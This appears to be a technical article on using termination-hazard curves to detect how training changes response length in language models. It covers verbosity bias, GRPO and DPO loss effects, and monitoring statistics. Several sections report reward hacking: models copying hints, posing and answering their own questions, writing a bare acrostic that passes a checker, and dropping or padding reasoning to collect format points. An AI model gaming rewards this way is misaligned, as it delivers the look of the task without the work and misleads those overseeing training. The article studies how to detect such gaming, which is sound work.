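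Demographers have known about this effect for decades. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) describes released convicts, who reoffend at a lower rate the longer they have been free. The rate could fall even if each person's risk stayed constant. If some have reformed and others are incorrigible, the incorrigible soon reoffend and leave the group. The paper also gives an example much like the one above, in which the robust members of two populations have the same death rate, but one population's frail members have a higher death rate than the other's. At older ages, that population appears healthier.

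Giving both checkpoints identical prompts doesn't prevent the problem, just as randomisation doesn't prevent it in a medical trial. The groups start out the same, but the treatment changes who remains in them. Hernán's 2010 commentary, *The Hazards of Hazard Ratios*, made this argument famous among epidemiologists. His example was a trial of hormone therapy in which the hazard ratio fell from 1.81 in the first year to about 0.70 after six years, as if a harmful treatment had become protective.

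Statisticians still disagree about how much this matters. Bartlett and colleagues argue that a hazard ratio still validly describes an effect on a whole population. In their example, a treatment halves the risk in both a high-risk and a low-risk group, but the combined ratio drifts from 0.5 up to about 0.73 before returning to 0.5. Each of these numbers is a correct comparison of the people still alive under the two treatments, though not the effect on any individual. Similarly, the 0.68 in the table is correct for the responses still running, and is wrong only if read as a change in the model's behavior on a given prompt.

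In *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025) argue that Hernán's readers worry too much. They simulated trials in which a treatment doubled everyone's hazard and half of the participants had a hidden trait that raised it further. When the trait multiplied the hazard by 5, the estimated overall hazard ratio was still about 1.8. Even when it multiplied the hazard by 25, the overall ratio was about 1.3, although the ratios for some individual years fell below 1. If fewer than 15% of the participants had an event, the bias was small even for a trait that multiplied the hazard by 10. They add that epidemiologists almost never find a risk factor that multiplies the hazard by 15 or more.

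This is less reassuring for language models. With a generous token limit, nearly all responses end before reaching it, so events are common. Hazards can also vary widely between prompts. If two prompts have hazards as steep as the one Shi and colleagues measured, and their typical answers differ in length by a few hundred tokens, their hazards at the same position can differ by far more than a factor of 25. Selection is therefore likely to matter more here than in most medical studies.

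### Declining hazards in AI agents

An analysis of AI agents raises a related difficulty. The research organisation METR tested agents on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long people take to do them. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant hazard of failing for each minute of human working time. Ord later changed his mind, and *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) describes an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull distribution to the same kind of data. The Weibull hazard is proportional to $t^{k-1}$, where $t$ is human working time, so it is constant if $k = 1$ and falls over time if $k$ is lower. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. The hazard drops by about 24% each time $t$ doubles if $k$ is 0.6, and by about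 35% if $k$ is 0.37.

Ord found this convincing, but he had already noted in a footnote to his earlier paper that a mixture of easier and harder tasks can produce a falling hazard, an objection Zhao later developed. He also pointed out in that paper that the human results combine people of different abilities, whereas each model has its own curve. So part of the gap between 0.37 and 0.6 could come from differences in ability among the humans.

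The same could happen with two checkpoints. If training widens the gap between the hazards for easy and hard prompts, the pooled hazard could fall more steeply even though the hazard for each prompt stays flat.

### Separating the prompts

The obvious remedy is to compare similar prompts. In the example, separate curves would give a hazard ratio of 1.6 for the quick prompts and 1 for the slow ones in every interval. Jiang and colleagues show why checking the pooled curve isn't enough. Their pooled curves for one of the Gemma models looked better, but at large token budgets the fitted chances of a correct answer were too high for the easiest questions and too low for the hardest.

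A developer who doesn't know in advance which prompts tend to get short responses can collect two batches of responses from the old checkpoint. The first is for grouping the prompts by how soon their responses end, and the second is for estimating the hazards used in the comparison. If the developer used the same batch for both, some prompts would land in the short group only because their responses happened to be short that time. The new checkpoint would then seem to end its responses later on those prompts, even if its behavior hadn't changed.

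Instead of sorting prompts into groups, the developer can add a term $u_p$ for each prompt $p$ to the regression. A common version treats these terms as draws from a bell curve, so that prompts with few responses borrow information from the rest. *Comparing multilevel and Bayesian spatial random effects survival models* describes multilevel models of this kind. The effect of training has to vary between prompts too:

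$$\log\frac{h_{jp}}{1-h_{jp}} = \alpha_j + u_p + (\beta + \gamma_j + v_p)\,z.$$

Without $v_p$, we would have to assume that training had the same effect on quick and slow prompts, which is false in the example. Reward hacking probably also affects some prompts much more than others.

Neither grouping nor prompt terms can fix selection within a prompt. The quick and slow responses in the example could all answer the same question, if half of them start by copying a hint and the other half start with a calculation. The pooled ratios for that question would again be 1.50, 0.94 and 0.68.

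### Comparing survival curves

*How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) recommends using differences between survival curves instead. These differences include every response that started, so selection can't distort them. In the example, the share of responses still running is 15 percentage points lower for the new checkpoint after the first interval, 10.5 points lower after the second, and about 6 points lower after the third. The difference correctly keeps the same sign throughout.

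Survival differences also average simply. After the first interval, the difference is 30 points for quick prompts and 0 for slow ones, and the overall difference is 15, halfway between. Hazard ratios don't average this way. Dumas and Stensrud give an example in which a treatment halves the hazard for patients with and without other illnesses, yet the combined ratio differs from 0.5 after the first year. The discrepancy is tiny, though, as their figures imply a combined ratio of about 0.51 in the fifth year.

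The drawback of survival curves is that the gap between them at any token also reflects earlier differences in hazard. If training changes the hazard only at around token 50, the curves can still be apart at token 500, so they show less clearly than hazard ratios where the change occurred. Developers should probably use survival curves to see whether responses end sooner overall and hazard ratios to decide which responses to read. Bogdanov and colleagues similarly reported survival curves and restricted means for their agents as well as the regression.

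A developer who already knows roughly how quickly shortcut responses end can use a mixture model to estimate how common they are. Vaupel and Yashin describe this for equipment that workers can make correctly or by a shortcut, with a known failure rate for each method. Suppose honest responses have a hazard of 0.1 in the first interval and responses that copy a hint have a hazard of 0.8. If the pooled hazard is 0.17, about 10% of the responses copy a hint, because $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.17$. But the estimate is accurate only if both hazards are, and the hazard for a new shortcut won't be known.

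### The fixed-prefix comparison

The hazard is an average of end-token probabilities, so it can rise because the model has become more likely to stop after the same text, or because it now writes different text. A fixed-prefix comparison separates these causes by running two checkpoints over the same stored texts and recording the end-token probability that each gives at every position. This takes little compute, since neither checkpoint generates text and each can process a whole stored text in one pass.

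Let $m(c, d)$ be the average end-token probability that checkpoint $c$ gives at some position to responses that checkpoint $d$ wrote and that are still running there. The two ordinary hazards are $m(\text{new},\text{new})$ and $m(\text{old},\text{old})$, and the difference between them splits into two parts:

$$h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}} = \underbrace{m(\text{new},\text{new}) - m(\text{old},\text{new})}_{\text{changed stopping rule}} + \underbrace{m(\text{old},\text{new}) - m(\text{old},\text{old})}_{\text{changed text}}.$$

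Suppose 1% of the old checkpoint's running responses have just given a bare answer, and the end-token probability is 0.2 after a bare answer and near zero elsewhere. The old hazard is then 0.002. If training raises the share of bare answers to 10% without changing these probabilities, the new hazard is 0.02. The old checkpoint's average end-token probability on the new texts would also be 0.02, so the entire increase comes from the change in the text.

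If training also raises the end-token probability after a bare answer to 0.8, the new hazard is 0.08. The changed stopping rule accounts for 0.06 of the increase on the new checkpoint's texts, but only 0.006 on the old checkpoint's texts, because bare answers are rare there. Developers should score both sets of texts, because a fixed-prefix comparison on old texts alone could easily miss a shortcut like copying hints, which mainly changes what the model writes.

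Late positions are harder to interpret because the new checkpoint might never have written the texts that lead up to them. If it gives each token of an old text a probability 2% lower than the old checkpoint did, it is only about 1/24,000 as likely to have written the first 500 tokens. A developer could give more weight to the texts that the new checkpoint is more likely to write, but a handful of texts would soon get almost all the weight. It seems better to restrict the comparison to early positions, or to report how unlikely the texts have become under the new checkpoint.

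Some evidence from DPO suggests where to look for each kind of change. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared a DPO-trained Llama 3 model with the model its DPO training started from. They had the DPO model answer 1,000 instructions and measured the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions at each position in its answers. This is a fixed-prefix comparison, but of the whole next-token distribution rather than just the end token's probability. The divergence was high at the start and fell substantially over the next few hundred tokens.

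If the end token follows the same pattern, DPO changes length mostly by changing how responses begin, and the two models stop at similar points when continuing the same long text. But a change in the end token's probability could easily go unnoticed in the overall divergence. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01, with the other tokens scaled down to match, adds only about 0.014 to the KL divergence, and the scale of Qi and colleagues' plot runs up to 0.35. They tested only one pair of models, so the pattern may not hold for other methods, such as GRPO.

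In another experiment, Qi and colleagues had the DPO model write the first part of each response and the original model write the rest. They wanted a better balance between reward and drift, but a developer could use the same technique to study stopping. If the old checkpoint finishes responses that the new one started, and they are as short as the new checkpoint's own, then the new checkpoint's openings cause the shortening. This takes more computation than scoring stored texts, but the old checkpoint writes every continuation itself.

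### False alarms

A developer who compares 40 checkpoints with a reference in 20 bins makes 800 comparisons. At the usual 5% significance level, about 40 of them would be false alarms if training had changed nothing. A single plot has the same problem if each bin gets its own 95% band, as in Jiang and colleagues' plots. With 20 independent bins, the chance that at least one band misses the true value is about 64%.

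The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 800 comparisons, a ratio must be about four standard errors from 1, instead of two, to count as significant. This is stricter than necessary when neighbouring checkpoints give similar results. A bootstrap correction is less strict. In each resample, the developer records the largest deviation from the original estimates, in standard errors, across all bins and checkpoints. The 95th percentile of these maxima then sets the width of all the bands.

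A developer can also check an alarm by running the two checkpoints again and testing only the bin that triggered it. Sampling new responses to the same prompts would rule out bad luck in the sampling, and using new prompts would also rule out bad luck in the choice of prompts.

Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one helps show when a sudden change happened but can miss a slow one. If the hazard in some bin rises by 5% per checkpoint, no single step looks alarming, but after 40 checkpoints the hazard is about seven times as high. Comparing every checkpoint with the starting model would catch this.

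These corrections don't account for honest training, which also changes hazards. A model that learns to answer more concisely or to finish within the token limit will stop at different points, and with enough responses almost any two checkpoints will show a statistically significant difference. To measure how much change is normal, a developer needs clean runs, in which the shortcut is unavailable or earns no reward. For the quiz, the developer could remove the hints from the training questions. The clean runs should use several random seeds, because two runs with the same data and settings can still develop differently.

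Each clean run provides one number, the largest deviation in any bin at any checkpoint. If the alarm threshold is the highest of these numbers from $n$ clean runs, the chance that another clean run exceeds it is $1/(n+1)$. The false-alarm rate per training run is about 17% with five clean runs and 5% with 19. Because each run contributes only its maximum, this method needs no further correction for the number of bins and checkpoints.

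Nineteen extra training runs would be far too expensive for a large model, so developers would have to accept a higher false-alarm rate or set thresholds on smaller models and hope they also work for the large one. The clean runs also have to match the monitored run in everything else that affects length, including the token limit, the treatment of cut-off responses and any reward for brevity. Otherwise, a difference in settings alone might cause an alarm.

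## Length changes caused by the reward

Verbosity bias is a tendency to rate longer answers more highly than their content deserves. People, reward models trained on their judgements, and language models used as judges all have this bias. Training with a slightly biased reward can make a model's answers much longer. Some rewards have the opposite bias and teach models to write too little. Researchers have measured how these biases change response lengths but not how they change hazards, so every statement here about the hazard in a particular training run is a prediction.

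### How a slight preference becomes a habit

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced verbosity bias from the preference data to the finished model. They used three datasets of paired answers: WebGPT, which has long answers to general questions, with human labels; Stack, which has technical answers ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, which has conversations in which a language model wrote one answer to be better than the other. For each dataset, they trained a reward model, then used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the reward model's scores.

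| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward models favoured them strongly, even among eight answers to the same prompt. To calculate the last row, the researchers sorted answers into 20-token bins by length and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. On WebGPT, it barely rose. The old and new answers hardly overlapped in length there, so the researchers also tried a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together but raised the within-bin share only to 15%. On Stack, the original answers were already close to the length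 limit, so the model could gain less reward by writing more.

The reward models seem to have learned the length bias from a minority of easy examples. For most training pairs, they barely distinguished the better answer from the worse one. When they were confident, they usually chose the longer answer, even when this was wrong. Balancing the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones removed the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, balancing hardly reduced the correlation. Balancing worked best on Stack, where PPO then produced shorter answers than the original model, and a judge preferred these answers to ordinary PPO's 57% of the time.

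Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that considers only length:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\ell}{L} - 1\right|,$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the answer and $L$ is a target somewhat above the original average. A panel of simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With the learned reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

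The judges' bias toward long answers can't fully explain this. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave even longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD, but these won only about half the time. Training on length without the KL penalty also worked worse on those two datasets. The researchers suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. If so, a model can learn something useful even from a crude preference for length, and a lower hazard doesn't prove that its answers have become worse.

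### What a preference for length does to the hazard

The reinforcement learning objective has a known optimum, which Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, use in their analysis. The fully trained model gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reward simply rises by $c$ for every token. Training then multiplies the probability of a response of length $T$ by $e^{aT}$, where $a = c/\beta$, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For a single prompt, the new hazard is

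$$h_{\text{new}}(t) = \frac{P(T=t)\,e^{at}}{\sum_{s \ge t} P(T=s)\,e^{as}},$$

where $P$ refers to the original model. Dividing by the old hazard gives

$$HR(t) = \frac{1}{E\bigl[e^{a(T-t)} \mid T \ge t\bigr]}.$$

Here, $T - t$ is how much more the original model would have written. If $a$ is positive, the ratio is below 1 wherever some responses would have continued, and it is lowest where they would have continued for longest. A steady preference for length therefore lowers the hazard throughout the response, while a preference for brevity makes $a$ negative and raises it.

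Even a small preference for length can have a large effect. If the original hazard is 0.01 at every position, the mean length is 100 tokens. Setting $a$ to about 0.005 halves the hazard and doubles the mean. With $\beta = 0.04$, the value in Singhal and colleagues' main runs, this doubling requires a reward of only 0.0002 per token. In their WebGPT run, the reward rose by about 0.7 while answers grew by 130 tokens, or roughly 0.005 per token. In this idealised calculation, a model with a preference that strong would never stop. Real training ends long before it reaches the optimum, and rewards don't keep rising linearly with length.

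The same formula applies to the end-token probability after a particular text. In the middle of a sentence, this probability is already close to zero, so it can barely fall. The largest falls should occur at natural stopping points. Suppose a model has finished a paragraph and has a 50% chance of ending there, but would otherwise write another 200 tokens. With $a = 0.005$, the chance of ending falls to 27%. A fixed-prefix comparison should detect this drop, but it would miss part of the reward's effect because training also favours openings that lead to long answers.

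### DPO and lengths beyond the training data

Park and colleagues used basic DPO, which learns only from stored answers, to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two datasets. In both, the preferred answers were slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens versus 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogue data and 37.9 versus 35.2 in a set of summaries of Reddit posts. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average as the stored ones, and many were longer than almost anything in the data. Weaker penalties for drifting from the original model led to longer answers.

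They explain this through $s(y)$, the implicit reward in the DPO loss. On the stored answers, it had little or no correlation with length. On answers that the trained model wrote itself, length explained 30% to 46% of its variance. DPO never compares the model's own answers with human preferences, so nothing in the training corrects this bias. (The form of the DPO loss may also contribute.)

On the dialogue data, answers grew to almost twice the length of the original model's within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data). The model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at about the same time, but length and drift kept increasing for the rest of the two epochs. GPT-4 is an unreliable judge of this problem. Park and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of models in which GPT-4's win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in the answers.

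Their remedy adds a length term to the loss. If people preferred answer A to answer B, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(s(A) - s(B) + \alpha(|A| - |B|)\bigr),$$

where $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the lengths and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. When the preferred answer is longer, the new term already accounts for part of the preference, so the model has less to learn from that pair. When it is shorter, the model has more to learn. On the dialogue data, the corrected model finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, although its answers were little more than half as long.

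With ordinary DPO, the hazard at natural stopping points would probably start to fall very early in training. Some fall is almost certain, since the new answers could hardly be longer than the stored ones unless the model had become less likely to stop where the stored answers usually end. But mean length would have revealed this problem within the first few checkpoints, and a hazard curve would mainly have shown where the extra text began.

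### Length inflation in 2026

Reward models are now much better, but answers still get longer during training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models on prompts from a public site where people compare chatbots. They used GRPO with a learned reward model and switched thinking mode off. They also tested a corrected method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³).

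| Model | Arena-Hard-Auto: score | Arena-Hard-Auto: tokens | AlpacaEval: score | AlpacaEval: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

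A language model judges the answers in both tests, but only the AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length. After GRPO, the smaller model's score rose by 19 points on the uncorrected test but fell by 6 points on AlpacaEval, which suggests that much of the apparent improvement came from verbosity. The larger model improved on both tests, so its longer answers were probably also somewhat better.

GR³ multiplies each response's reward by

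$$\frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell},$$

where $\ell$ is the response's length and $\bar\ell$ is the average for its group. In these runs, $\alpha$ was only 0.00133. A response 50% longer than average therefore lost less than 0.1% of its reward relative to an average one. This can still matter because GRPO rescales the differences within a group, so length can decide the outcome when the responses are otherwise about equally good. Under ordinary GRPO, length kept rising throughout training. Under GR³, it rose at first and then came back down.

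Ordinary GRPO should lower the hazard throughout. If the pooled hazard was roughly constant initially, as Xiang and colleagues found for most ordinary language models, doubling the mean length would require halving the hazard at every position. That change would be noticeable without a hazard curve. The GR³ version of Qwen3-8B would be a more interesting test, because its mean length on Arena-Hard-Auto hardly changed although training clearly changed its answers. Its hazard might have stayed the same, or risen at some positions and fallen at others.

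Li and colleagues also report a case where an overall mean hides a change. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on mathematics with GRPO and a reward for correct answers. Its responses became 16% and 11% shorter on two sets of hard competition problems, but 14% and 25% longer on two easier sets. The average length across the four sets fell by only 5%. On the set where length grew most, the model wrote about 1,000 more tokens per problem, but accuracy stayed at 92.1%. Responses to hard problems may have become shorter because training limited them to about 16,000 tokens. A hazard model should show a lower hazard of termination on easy problems and a higher one on hard problems, but separate mean lengths for each set are enough to detect the change.

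### A model that asks itself questions

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Russian company T-Tech built a model for more than 200 internal applications. The deployed model has 32 billion parameters, but the team first tested its training methods on Qwen3-8B. On a Russian version of Arena-Hard, answers averaged 1,388 tokens after supervised fine-tuning and 2,064 after DPO, while the score rose from 74.9 to 85.1. Changing the training data to favour shorter preferred answers only reduced the average to 2,010 tokens.

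The team then tried GRPO instead of DPO, with the reward model's score as the only signal, but this made the problem worse. The model learned to generate extra questions and answer them, which raised its reward because the reward model scored long responses higher. Adding a length penalty and making the KL penalty ten times as strong reduced the average length to 1,220 tokens, with a score of 86.0, slightly better than DPO.

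Self-posed questions should change the hazard more distinctively than general wordiness does. The end-token probability should fall sharply after the answer to the user's question, where the model used to stop, and might then rise briefly at the end of each additional answer. A developer could test this by giving both checkpoints the same stored answers, each complete except for the end token, and comparing the probability of stopping. General wordiness would also make the original answer end later.

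The team's plot of mean length over training steps already showed the growth, and reading a few long responses would have revealed the cause. Estimating hazards might help more if only a small share of responses contained such questions, because the mean would then change less.

A change in mean length can also appear on some sets of prompts but not others. Tsymboi and colleagues trained two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, one with a general reward model and one with a reward model adapted to the company's own preference data. On the public Russian Arena-Hard test, responses from both versions averaged 1,261 tokens. On the company's own prompts, the first averaged 286 tokens and the second 362, and the second also scored lower. The researchers suspect that the adapted reward model had picked up superficial preferences about style.

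### When the reward favours short answers

Judge models can also favor shorter text. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) tried to make a small Qwen model write Chinese essays that sounded less artificial. A language model compared pairs of candidate essays, and Qian kept the pairs where it chose the same essay in both orders. The chosen essay was shorter in 68% of these pairs. After DPO on 240 of them, the median length fell from 237 characters to 75, although the prompts asked for about 300.

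Qian had set an acceptable length range in advance and rejected this model before running any quality comparison. An earlier run with 89 pairs had a milder effect, with a median of 151 characters. The judge preferred essays from that run to the original model's 83% of the time, and they no longer contained the repetition seen in the originals. Some of the shortening was therefore probably an improvement, but the median doesn't show how much.

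To remove the length difference from the data, Qian trained another version only on pairs whose lengths differed by at most 30 characters, but its essays were still too short. (The paper gives their median length as both 121 and 170 characters.) Qian's explanation is that the judge liked a colloquial style, and colloquial writing tends to be short. The final version added a supervised term that trained the model to imitate the preferred essays. This limited the shortening, and the judge still preferred the new essays 77% of the time.

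One would expect the collapsed model to have a higher termination hazard throughout the essay, with the largest increases at the ends of sentences. Alternatively, the model may have learned to plan shorter essays from the start. A fixed-prefix comparison could help separate these explanations, but the median length was enough to reject the model.

### Skipping the work

A reward that depends on only one part of the task can also shorten responses, even if it doesn't directly favour brevity. To teach their model to follow instructions, Tsymboi and colleagues initially used programs that checked whether a response satisfied a stated constraint. In one case, the user asked how many people in a sample of 250 Americans would be expected to have allergies, given that one in five do, and the model had to write its answer as an acrostic spelling "EXAMPLE". The model wrote the seven letters on separate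 lines and stopped. During this training, average reward rose while average length fell sharply.

The team fixed this by adding a measure of quality. A response that passed the check received a bonus if a reward model scored it above the average score of a larger model's answers to the same prompt, and a penalty otherwise.

The hazard should spike just after the shortest text that passes the check. The length of that text varies by constraint, so the spike would be clearest in separate curves for each type of constraint. Pooling all the types could merge many sharp spikes into a broad rise at early positions.

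Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, found a similar collapse at Meta. Their models reasoned about whether a piece of content broke a policy, then gave a verdict. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 and often had almost no content. The rate of factual errors also fell, but the researchers attribute most of this apparent improvement to the shorter reasoning, which contained fewer statements that could be wrong.

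Here, the hazard should spike just after the verdict, which now comes much earlier. The model probably already stopped reliably after a verdict, so the end-token probability there may not have changed. A fixed-prefix comparison would then attribute most of the increase in the hazard to changed text. Separate hazards for the two stages should show the reasoning ending sooner and the answer stage changing little. Mean length showed the collapse clearly in this case too.

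Liu and colleagues then added a reward for keeping the reasoning within a target range of lengths. For Qwen3-8B, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed at 0.49. Adding a reward for the quality of the reasoning raised it to 0.61, although the margins of error overlap. For a Qwen2.5 model, the score rose from 0.47 to 0.54 with the length reward and to 0.60 with both rewards. Longer reasoning is therefore not necessarily better. Once length is part of the reward, a healthy mean length is also weak evidence of good reasoning, because the model has been trained to produce it.

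*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) shows how a model can meet a length requirement without doing the work. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark and to explain why. A correct prediction earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model could earn another point for including the markers around its reasoning and the label before its answer. The reward did not measure the quality of the explanation.

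Partway through training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the model stopped writing any reasoning but continued to receive the points for format. The researchers then penalised responses shorter than 600 characters and strengthened the KL penalty, after which the model repeated three or four sentences before giving its prediction. Training it on example explanations before reinforcement learning worked better and kept its reasoning coherent under DAPO. Accuracy was similar, at 71.4% with the examples and 72.7% without them. The missing explanations were a failure because the researchers wanted reasons as well as predictions, but a developer who cared only about predictions might not object.

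Before the length penalty, the hazard should spike just after the answer, very early in the response. A complete loss of reasoning would also be obvious from the mean length. After the penalty, the hazard should stay close to zero up to 600 characters and spike soon after. The mean length could then look acceptable even though the reasoning was only padding, but a cluster of endings just past the threshold would give a developer a reason to read those responses. A histogram of lengths in characters would show the same cluster.

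## Length changes caused by the loss function

Response length can drift during training even when the reward does not depend on length. The reward scores each response, and the loss function turns those scores into changes in the probabilities of individual tokens. Some loss functions divide by the number of tokens in the response, so two responses with the same score but different lengths can affect the model differently.

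### How GRPO weights each token

Let $y_1, \ldots, y_G$ be the model's responses to one prompt, and $|y_i|$ the number of tokens in response $i$. The advantage $A_i$ is the response's score minus the group's average, which the original version of GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, write the quantity that GRPO maximises for each prompt as an average over the $G$ responses, in which the term for response $i$ is

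$$\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\bigl(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr).$$

The sum is over the response's tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. With clipping, a token stops affecting the update once its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction.

At the first update on a new batch, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Apart from the constant $1/G$, each token in response $i$ then has a weight of $A_i/|y_i|$. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, derive the same weight and split it by outcome. If the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, all wrong answers to a prompt have the same advantage, so only their lengths give them different weights. With advantages of 1 and −1, the weights per token are:

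| | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Wrong answer | −0.01 | −0.001 |

Training therefore discourages each token of the long wrong answer only a tenth as strongly as each token of the short wrong answer. Among right answers, it encourages the tokens of the short one most strongly.

The standard gradient in reinforcement learning multiplies every token's contribution by the reward for the whole response, so GRPO's first update is the same as a standard update with a reward of $A_i/|y_i|$. Under that reward, a wrong answer scores better if it is longer, even though the weights in each response still add up to 1 or −1.

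Even with this bias, GRPO doesn't necessarily make responses longer on average. In the earlier example, two of the eight responses were right, and the advantages before rescaling were 0.75 for right answers and −0.25 for wrong ones. Suppose one right answer and three wrong ones are 100 tokens long, and the other four responses are 1,000. Dividing by length gives the right 100-token answer a weight of 0.0075 and each wrong one −0.0025, which add up to zero. The weights at 1,000 tokens also add up to zero, so there is no overall pressure on length. The bias matters if the text so far gives some indication of whether the answer will be right. The model can then learn to finish quickly when a solution is going well and to keep writing when it isn't.

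### Removing the division

When DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with GRPO, responses grew throughout training, and many people saw this as a sign of better reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO's division by response length may explain part of the growth. Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), drops this division. It also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, because that division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

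A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on mathematics problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. With both methods, responses got longer as the reward rose. They kept getting longer under GRPO after the reward had started to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. Wrong answers on the test sets were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was similar. Because Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from removing each one.

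Liu and colleagues also checked five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divide by response length, although the PPO formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers copied the division from pretraining code, where it makes no difference because all sequences have the same length. A developer therefore has to read the training code, not just the name of the algorithm, to find out whether a run has this bias.

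### GRPO, DAPO and GSPO in 2026

DAPO divides the loss by the total number of tokens in the group instead of by the length of each response. Within a group, each token's weight is then proportional to its response's advantage, so a long wrong answer no longer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one.

Nohara and colleagues compared the two approaches with no length penalty in the reward. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO, its wrong answers were much longer than its right ones. They saw the same pattern with DRPO, which also divides by the length of each response. A small DeepSeek-R1 model trained more stably. They attribute the difference to how much the lengths of responses to the same prompt varied at the start. The standard deviation was 110% of the mean for the Qwen model and 45% for the DeepSeek model, so the weights in the Qwen model's groups differed much more.

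Responses can still grow without the division. In the same study, a DAPO-trained Qwen3-4B-Base wrote more than 12,000 tokens on average on a set of competition problems and got 19.5% right. A version trained with a length penalty wrote about 6,600 tokens and got 24.7% right. But in most settings Nohara and colleagues tested, a model's most common answer to a problem was right more often when the model wrote more. Individual answers also became more scattered, which eventually cancelled out the benefit.

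Batch size can determine whether responses get longer or shorter. In preliminary runs with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the team generated responses to 512 prompts at a time and used them in updates of 32 prompts each. Response length and test accuracy both fell. When they generated responses to 64 prompts and used them all in one update, length rose steadily and accuracy did not fall.

They also tried GFPO, which is meant to shorten responses by training only on the shortest ones, in this case 8 out of 16. Responses became longer than with plain DAPO. The researchers suspect this happened because GFPO discarded long wrong answers that training would otherwise have discouraged. Early in training, GFPO had appeared to work in their plots because the software calculated mean length after removing the longest responses. A hazard estimated from the same filtered responses would also be wrong, so developers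 should store all responses before filtering.

The clearest example of responses getting shorter comes from Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO). In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen vision-language model, changing only the loss function between runs. Its responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. The reward included a penalty for approaching the token limit, but the penalty was the same in both runs, so it can't explain the difference by itself.

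GSPO replaces the ratios for single tokens with one ratio for the whole response,

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|},$$

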